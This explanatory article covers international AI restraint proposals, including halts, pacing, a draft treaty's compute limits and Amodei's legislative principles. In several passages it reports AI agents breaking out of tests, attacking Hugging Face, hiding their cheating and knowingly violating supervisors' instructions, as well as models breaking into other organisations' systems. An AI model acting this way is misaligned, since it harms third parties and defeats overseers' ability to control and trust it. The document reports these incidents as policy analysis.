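# Coordinated restraint in AI development: international agreements, pauses, and the argument over central and divided control

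## What coordination, pauses and fragmentation mean in AI

Coordinated restraint in AI means that several companies or states act together to slow or stop the development of the most capable AI systems. These systems, and the companies that build them, are called frontier AI. Most people who want restraint are worried about superintelligence, AI that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. They want it delayed, built only under certain conditions, or never built. Their opponents expect an agreement either to fail or to succeed and give someone too much power. So far the argument is mostly about hypothetical restraint. Nautilus reported in late 2026 that the governments of the United States and China had refused to slow AI through regulation.

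### Who would have to hold back

Only a few companies develop frontier AI. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto judges that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier, and he thinks the others will struggle to catch up. At least Google probably belongs with them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to take first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard of model ability, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also build large models. The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, places all three behind the Americans, attributes the American lead mainly to better access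 to chips, and doubts that it will last.

Each of these companies answers to either the American or the Chinese government, and each government watches the other. President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. According to The Brussels Times's *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026), China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the American proposal as fearmongering, although the two presidents did agree on a line for reporting AI emergencies.

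AI companies depend on a supply chain with very few suppliers. Nvidia, AMD and Intel lead the market for AI chips, and TSMC of Taiwan dominates the manufacturing. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips, and it depends on a single German firm, Zeiss, for the mirrors. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article in which several researchers argue that a global pause is feasible. The Berkeley statistician William Fithian, who co-wrote the article, told Nautilus that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months. So many proposals about AI focus on chips because they come from few suppliers and are hard to hide in such large numbers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for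 AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a plan for a chip registry that could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

### Forms of restraint

Proposals differ in how much they would restrain AI development and in who would do the restraining. People often confuse the two in public debate.

Shared standards are at the light end of coordination. Developers keep building and competing, but agree on what each must show before it builds something more capable. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 essay by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, takes this approach. They want companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new level of capability. They also want limits, which could loosen over time, on how far superintelligence outstrips people, and this goes some way beyond a pure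 safety standard.

Pacing goes further by slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), largely popularised the term in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he states explicitly that he does not mean a halt to training. He later suggested that a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies took a more cautious position, signing a statement that urges the US government to help develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown but does not ask anyone to slow down yet, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Some signatories doubted in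 their own comments that pacing would do more good than harm.

A halt is a stop to training more capable systems, and a pause is a halt that is meant to end. An open letter in March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months, while the "hardwired" pause that Fithian and more than two dozen other researchers proposed in October 2026 would last about ten years. Under their proposal, factories would switch from making chips that can train new models to making chips that can only run existing ones, a task called inference, so people would keep the AI they have.

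An indefinite halt lasts until certain conditions are met. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would hold until developers can build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades. A permanent ban goes further. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would impose one on superintelligent AI in the United States.

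Any of these can come from one company, several companies together, one state, or several states by treaty. A single company can act immediately. Anthropic says it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September 2026. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would require government support. A state can bind all the companies on its territory, as Casar and Sanders want to do, but none abroad. A treaty has the widest reach and is the hardest to get, but its terms need not be drastic. The "NPT for AI", named after the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would only bar members from using advanced chips for excessively risky training runs, and would limit non-members' access to those chips.

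When more than one party is under a restraint, defection means breaking it, openly or secretly, while others keep it. Verification is anything that lets one party check that another is complying. Amodei's first step, embedded evaluators, is a verification measure. These are outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's.

What a person's stated view on pausing AI means can depend on who would pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then get there first. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this sounds like an objection to America pausing alone. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. The request is fair, because a person can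 consistently reject an American pause and accept one that includes everyone relevant.

### Compute, capability thresholds and recursive self-improvement

A rule on AI development needs something to measure, and the most common choice is compute, the chips and computing time that go into training and running a model. Researchers often count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Anthropic's proposed rules for US developers start at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and cover only firms with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. DeepSeek-R1,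 a Chinese model, took roughly 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. The treaty would prohibit a new run of that size, while Anthropic's rules would not cover it.

A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but algorithms improve, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. This has led to interest in capability thresholds, which are measured levels of ability at which a rule or safeguard starts to apply. Anthropic wants to move from compute to capability thresholds eventually. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Capability thresholds require good tests, and nobody can run them until somebody has built the model or something close to it.

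Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the work of building more capable AI. It is "full" when no human takes part. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the process was starting to happen across the industry. If he is right, restraint gets harder to arrange over time, because each generation of models speeds up the development of the next. Scher and colleagues want the halt they propose to be in place before anyone builds a system that can automate AI research.

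### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world, which left safety researchers little to do with the extra months. He says he changed his mind because of the speed-up he attributes to AI-assisted research and an incident in July 2026. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke out to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, after concluding that it might hold the answers to the test. The damage was small, but Amodei worries about a more capable swarm of models with the same disposition.

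The evidence that AI is advancing quickly is strong for work that is easy to check and weak for work that requires judgement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take a human, and published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to a summary by Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR staff also investigated Anthropic from the inside. They estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration.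 But the plausible range ran from 1.3 to 3 times, and outsiders can't check the figure because Anthropic redacted some of the most important findings. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmark forecasts and real work is growing, based on his reading of data from inside OpenAI and Google. Forecasts of full recursive self-improvement depend heavily on how much of AI research is easy to check, which nobody yet knows.

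### Three meanings of decentralisation

People who distrust a central power over AI often say they want decentralisation. The word covers at least three different things.

Divided control can mean that there are many developers, so no single company owns the frontier. OpenAI argues for this, saying that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. It can also mean that many people have a copy of a model they can run and alter. This depends on whether any developer releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are published, rather than on how many developers there are. Open-weight models can also reach places where chip controls limit access to hardware. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), China cannot easily buy the newest training chips but can build on open-weight models that US labs trained with them. In a political sense, divided control means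 fragmentation, where authority is divided among many independent states or institutions, each able to make its own rules. Exit (leaving an authority's reach) and secession (a territory or group leaving in order to govern itself) belong to this political sense.

A person can consistently support decentralised government and oppose decentralised AI capability. For example, a citizen of Uruguay might want every country to stay fully sovereign, and be glad to see more small states, but want no more than a handful of guarded sites on Earth to hold a model that could help design a pandemic virus.

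Policy positions also mix these senses. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) sets out the policy of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which wants start-ups to be able to challenge the large AI companies. But the firm also wants the federal government to lead in governing AI development and to set one national standard for transparency, while states police harmful uses.

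### The two fears

One fear is that nobody can stop a dangerous race. Even if every developer would prefer that all of them slow down, each might keep going because it can't trust the others to stop. Anthropic wrote in a June 2026 report, which Goldstein quotes, that developers would be strongly tempted to break a pause in secret, since one that kept going might end up in front.

The other fear is that one actor gains the power to stop everyone else. Altman expressed a version of this fear in September 2026, when he warned of power concentrating in a single person or company, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). That actor could also be a government or a treaty body. The extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent threats to its own rule.

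The debate is hard because the remedies for the first fear worsen the second. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 high-end AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities, restrict some kinds of research, and let the coalition disrupt forbidden projects. A treaty might not hold without powers like these, but they would give an American-Chinese council a say over what people everywhere may compute. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement opens some paths to authoritarian abuse. They judge the risk smaller than on the present course, and much of the disagreement is about whether they are right.

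| Position | What its holders want | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Halt or ban | No training toward superintelligence, for a decade, until it is safe, or ever | Scher and colleagues; Fithian and his co-authors; Sanders and Casar |
| Pacing | Slower progress, with outside checks and limits on recursive self-improvement | Amodei; Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis have voiced support |
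| Shared standards | Continued competition, with safeguards due at each capability threshold | OpenAI |
| No agreed slowdown | Continued development at full speed | Trump; the Chinese government; Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang resist Amodei's proposal |
| Single authority | One body able to prevent catastrophe anywhere | Bostrom has explored the case, along with its dangers |
| Many developers | Open competition under national rules | Ramaswamy and colleagues |
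| Many political authorities | Independent jurisdictions, and a right to leave them | Some libertarians, including advocates of seasteading and of new "network states" |

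## The case for an international halt

People who want an international halt believe that superintelligence could kill everyone, and that no single company or country can prevent this by being careful. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known version of the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, humanity will go extinct. Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, cite this thesis but argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be enough to justify a halt.

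### The argument

The first premise is that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe. Training an AI model adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well, but nobody can tell from the weights how it will act in a situation unlike its training. So developers can't simply give a model the goals they want. Getting a model to have suitable goals is called alignment. Scher and colleagues doubt that developers will solve it in time, because they haven't solved easier problems. Users can still trick models into breaking their rules, and models still cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts.

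Incidents in 2026 showed that developers don't have reliable control of their current models. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). These incidents are weaker evidence about superintelligence, because someone might find a better method of control before it is built. Experts are divided on the danger. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, which Scher and colleagues cite, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans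 at every task.

Advocates of a halt also argue that a single failure could be irreversible. Scher and colleagues accept that humanity would probably survive even a catastrophic misuse of AI, such as a large cyberattack or an engineered pathogen. A superintelligence with its own goals would be different because it could stop people from correcting the mistake. It might kill people to prevent them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. If the hardest alignment problems only appear in systems this capable, researchers can't learn from failures in the usual way.

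It also wouldn't matter where the failure happened. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states low, even though India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it and North Korea left it. A treaty on superintelligence with that record would have failed four times. This premise is most doubtful if AI improves gradually, because weaker systems might then fail in similar ways while people can still recover, and researchers could learn from those failures.

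Another argument for a halt is that AI developers are racing one another, and each one that keeps going shortens the time they all have for safety work. Many of the people building frontier AI say they would prefer to go slower. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, reports that Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too, and that Amodei said something similar about slowing down a month later.

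Some companies hope to save time by getting AI to do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while systems strong enough to solve it may be too dangerous to trust. They argue that nobody should be confident in the plan, though they don't claim it is certain to fail. Much of the disagreement between Amodei, who believes AI can be built safely, and people who want a halt seems to be about how much confidence the plan deserves.

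Proponents conclude that development has to stop everywhere until stated conditions are met. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. An American-Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere might gain a couple of years. They want an early halt because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cite the same uncertainty against Amodei's plan. They argue that regulators can't safely approve models case by case if nobody knows how to measure a model's potential dangers, Common Dreams reported.

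The 10% version of the argument is easier to defend than Yudkowsky and Soares's because it leaves room for a lot of doubt about each premise. But it makes the benefits lost during a halt matter more. Almost any halt is worth trying if extinction is nearly certain, but at a 10% risk, a halt has to remove a good part of that risk, and the gain has to outweigh the medical advances and prosperity people would give up in the meantime. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan forgoes some benefits of AI, and point out that governments already impose strict rules on risks hundreds of times less likely, such as those from nuclear plants. This comparison is a good reason to take a 10% risk seriously, but it can't be used to estimate how much of the risk a halt would remove.

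### From an open letter to a bill

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the first prominent call for a pause. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 1,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No major laboratory paused. The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 called instead for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with no fixed period, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably". Tens of thousands of people signed it, according to Scher and colleagues.

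Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It goes further than the Statement because its ban would be permanent. It would also pause advanced AI development in the United States until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The department would monitor frontier systems and oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could get up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution.

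The bill's definition of superintelligence may still be unsettled. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Arguably, this already describes models on sale. The press release for the bill's introduction, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, gives a narrower definition that covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity. It's hard to see how a developer could check in advance that a planned model would fall outside either definition.

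The bill would direct the US government to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence abroad, but the American pause would begin whether or not other countries agreed. By Scher and colleagues' estimate, diplomats would then have about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who co-wrote the proposal for a ten-year hardwired pause, told Nautilus that a temporary American pause might get China interested in a joint one, but nobody has tried it.

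The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher in OpenAI's safety group and an engineer at Google DeepMind, but that it was unlikely to pass Congress. Trump would presumably veto it. He told the United Nations that week that "we will only encourage superintelligence", though Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* suggests he didn't know the word had a specific meaning. He had just ordered his administration to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

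### What the draft treaty would require

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 is the most detailed plan for a halt. It has 15 articles, each with a commentary, and they call the numbers in it best guesses.

Articles I and II forbid members to develop superintelligence or let anyone in their territory do so, and require them to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop it elsewhere. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors couldn't test for that directly, so the draft treats any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever purpose the developer claims.

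Article III of the treaty creates an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. The Council can act only when all its members agree. The Director-General, who heads a technical body below the Council, can tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Other countries can join the treaty, and the Council can add members, but Article XIV allows the Council to amend the treaty without the consent of countries that aren't on the Council.

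Article IV bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and sets a lower limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for further training of existing models. Without the lower limit, anyone could keep improving a powerful open-weight model. Developers of medium-sized runs would have to hand over their code, give supervised access to their data, and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. They could only use techniques on an approved list. The technical body could allow exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

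Article V limits unmonitored chip clusters to the computing power of 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip common in data centres in 2025. Sixteen H100s running at half capacity would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and about two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Countries would have 120 days to find every larger cluster, move it to a declared facility if necessary, and register it. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work. Articles VI and VII extend monitoring to chip factories and to how the chips are used, and Article X adds inspections and protection for whistleblowers.

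In Articles VIII and IX, Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across many scattered sites, AI chip manufacturing, and chip design. The technical body would decide which projects to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. For prohibited work, the ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

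Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them, although they could still rent monitored chips in member countries. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, Article XII would let members respond with sanctions or, as a last resort, sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes. Members could not retaliate against each other for such actions. Article XII would also apply to members that cheat. Taiwan needs special treatment, because it makes most of the world's AI chips but China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangement, under which Taiwan accepts international inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

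The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of success over several years and agree that their methods work. They also want strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to carry out any further development cautiously. The treaty text includes none of these conditions. The Council would have to agree to relax the limits, so either the United States or China could block an end to the halt on its own.

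Either could also leave under Article XV with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. A superpower determined to build superintelligence would probably refuse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions. As one remedy, they suggest switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips.

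They don't expect governments to accept all this at once, so they outline a path that starts with a joint declaration, then adds secure lines of communication and advance notice of large training runs. The emergency line that Trump and Xi agreed on resembles one of these early steps, but neither government has accepted any limit on training.

### Where current models would fall

GPT-6 Astra shows how far the draft's limits are below current practice. Fithian estimated that it took more than 100,000 chips four to six months. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the number format that the treaty uses. If OpenAI had 100,000 chips of that speed and ran them at half capacity, they would do about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, for a total of roughly 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in four months or nearly 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> in six.

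Training GPT-6 Astra probably took 500 to 800 times the compute at which the prohibition begins. Even if this estimate is ten times too high, the run is far over the limit. Sixteen H100s would need about a thousand years to complete the same run.

| Training run | Treatment under the draft | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval needed | About a week on 16 H100s |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Inspectors must approve and monitor it | Up to two years on 16 H100s |
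| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Prohibited, with some exceptions | DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10<sup>24</sup>), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10<sup>24</sup>), GPT-6 Astra (roughly 5 to 8 × 10<sup>26</sup>) |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Prohibited | A large upgrade to a published open-weight model |

People could keep using all three models in the table, but the prohibition would apply to new models much smaller than the ones that worry most people. Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low limit, partly because better algorithms could make smaller models more capable.

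### Better algorithms weaken a compute limit

Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would match today's runs of 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> in one year and 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> in two. In a little under six years, a permitted run could produce a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

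The Council could keep lowering the limit, but not for long. To hold AI ability constant, it would have to cut the limit from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> in just over four years, which would prohibit training runs that 16 chips can finish in a week. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be powerful enough to matter, and Scher and colleagues say monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible.

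They propose restricting research as well. Even an imperfect restriction could help. If it cut the yearly improvement from a factor of three to a factor of 1.3, it would be about 24 years, instead of six, before a permitted run could reach GPT-6 Astra's level. These averages can mislead, though, because some improvements come all at once. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, or nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. Another discovery like it, or an approach to AI that needs far fewer chips, could make the limits obsolete with little warning.

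### Limits on research reach into ordinary science

The compute limit therefore depends on the limits on research, which are harder to defend. Scher and colleagues call such limits "normally a bad idea" and try to keep them narrow. Their draft explicitly permits work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis and climate modelling. They also think few people would be affected. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress at the frontier.

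But methods developed for one application can be useful in others. A statistician who finds a more efficient way to train a model on medical scans may have found a better way to train a chatbot. The limits on chips are broader still, because some of the processes that make AI chips also make phone chips. A ban on advances in making AI-relevant chips would therefore affect much of the semiconductor industry. The companies most involved in AI hardware employ about a million people, although only a small fraction do the crucial research. Scher and colleagues expect negligible collateral damage outside AI, which seems too optimistic for semiconductors.

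Supporters of a halt cite several precedents. In 1975 biologists meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private researchers produced it. These cases show that governments and scientists can restrict research. But nuclear secrecy covered a narrower subject than machine learning, and it remains unresolved whether applying it to private research is constitutional. The United States also used arms-export rules to hold back private work on cryptography until 1996.

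AI systems that can do research would make the problem worse. The draft relies on governments keeping track of a small number of skilled people, but it lets everyone keep running existing models. When Scher and colleagues wrote it, those models didn't seem able to speed up AI research much. If Amodei is right that this had begun to change by September 2026, a permitted model on a permitted chip could do some of the research the treaty prohibits. Governments would then have to monitor what people ask their models to do. Scher and colleagues warned that if the world waited too long, enforcement would require more invasive controls and might become impossible.

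## The case for slowing down without stopping

Supporters of pacing share many of the fears behind calls for a halt, but they want companies to keep building more capable AI, but no faster than safety work allows. People would lose fewer of AI's benefits than under a halt, and governments wouldn't have to ban research. However, everyone would have to trust developers to learn how to make each generation safe while building it.

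### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Employees of the companies publicly backed the idea in July 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke out of their tests. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asks the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing frontier development if that becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,100 signatories by early September, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the number later passed 1,200. They included Amodei, his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter.

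People who disagreed about whether a slowdown was already needed could all sign, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many employees want one.

### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei went further and called for an immediate slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he compares slowing down in 2023, when models could hardly deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models a gold mine by comparison. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it for alignment. He would also use the time for testing and for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned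 agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

This is a reasonable argument against the six-month pause proposed in 2023. But if researchers learn the most from the most capable models, the best time to slow down is always just before models become dangerous, and nobody knows when that will be. Scher and colleagues want an early halt largely because of this uncertainty.

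Amodei's plan has three steps, which he says companies and governments don't have to take strictly in order. The first is for every frontier company to accept embedded evaluators. They would have desks, badges, company computers and access similar to that of the company's own risk teams, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). They could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that merely made it look bad. Amodei borrows the idea from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff.

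Next, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law, so Amodei wants the US government to grant an exemption. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while keeping the export controls on chips. He raises the idea of an international speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He compares it to the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles, and thinks it is just barely possible.

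Infobae objected that Anthropic had committed only to letting in outside evaluators, which is different from slowing down. That is true, but a company that did slow down would need some way to convince its rivals that it had. Amodei calls the evaluators the key step in verifying any commitment to pacing.

### Five principles for a law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei turned to legislation. He argues that the rules should be compulsory, as they are in aviation and medicine, because a single company that ignores voluntary standards could endanger the public. They would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes five principles.

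Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's alignment, its security, and their ability to monitor it, both when they start training it and when they start using it internally. Checks at release come too late for some dangers. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Companies would also have to report serious incidents.

**Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside firms would test models for biological, cybersecurity, loss-of-control and national security risks. Regulators could block the training, internal use or release of any model that posed an unacceptable risk. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that regulators would have to follow clear procedures.

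**Embedded evaluators.** This would turn the first step of the September plan into a legal duty for every frontier company.

Amodei accepts AI as an aid to research but wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Under his proposal, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.

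**Pacing the frontier.** Regulators would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute. He would let a qualified agency set the thresholds and does not propose specific ones himself.

This last principle avoids a weakness of the draft treaty, whose compute limit would allow more capable models as algorithms improved. But a regulator who wants to block a training run has to predict what the model will be able to do. This is one reason for the interest in perplexity, which developers can use to partly forecast how capable a model will be.

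### How the wait would slow the loop

Suppose a company finishes a model that is much better at AI research than its last one. Today its engineers can immediately use the model to write code and run experiments for its successor. The successor arrives sooner, then speeds up work on the model after that. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, though code is only part of research.

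Under Amodei's proposal, engineers would have to wait two or three months before using the new model for this work. In the meantime, they would use older models, and safety researchers would study the new one before it influenced the design of another. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

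If a generation of models takes six months and nobody works on the next one during the wait, a wait of two or three months would stretch each generation to eight or nine months. The company would produce 1.5 or 1.33 generations a year instead of two, a cut of a quarter or a third. But Amodei's proposal wouldn't stop all work on the next model. If the company worked at half its usual speed during a three-month wait, the wait would add only a month and a half. In general, a wait of *w* months adds *w* × (1 − *f*) months, where *f* is the speed of work during the wait as a share of the usual speed.

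| Case | Months per generation | Generations per year | Reduction in pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 6 | 2 | none |
| Two-month wait, all other work stops | 8 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Three-month wait, all other work stops | 9 | 1.33 | 33% |
| Two-month wait, other work at half speed | 7 | 1.71 | 14% |
| Three-month wait, other work at half speed | 7.5 | 1.6 | 20% |

Half speed is a plausible guess. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, probably mostly because of AI, and the company would still have its older models during the wait. At half speed, gaining a year would take eight to twelve generations. So the wait alone can't provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants, unless the dangerous models are still several years away. Most of that extra time would have to come from the capability thresholds or from longer waits.

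The wait would matter more if the loop got faster. If each new model doubled the speed of research, so that successive generations took 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, the fourth new model would arrive after about 11 months without a wait. If research stopped during a three-month wait for each model, the fourth would arrive after about 20 months, and the company could never produce more than four generations a year. If engineers kept working with whichever older models had finished their own waits, the fourth would arrive after 15 months and the loop would keep accelerating. These figures leave out training time, which was probably four to six months for GPT-6 Astra and would also slow the loop.

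The exemption for safety work is another weak point. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that under Anthropic's 14-day rule, the company itself decides which work counts as safety. A better way to filter training data, for example, might make the next model both more honest and more capable. Embedded evaluators could check how a company classifies its work, but they would often have to make a judgement call.

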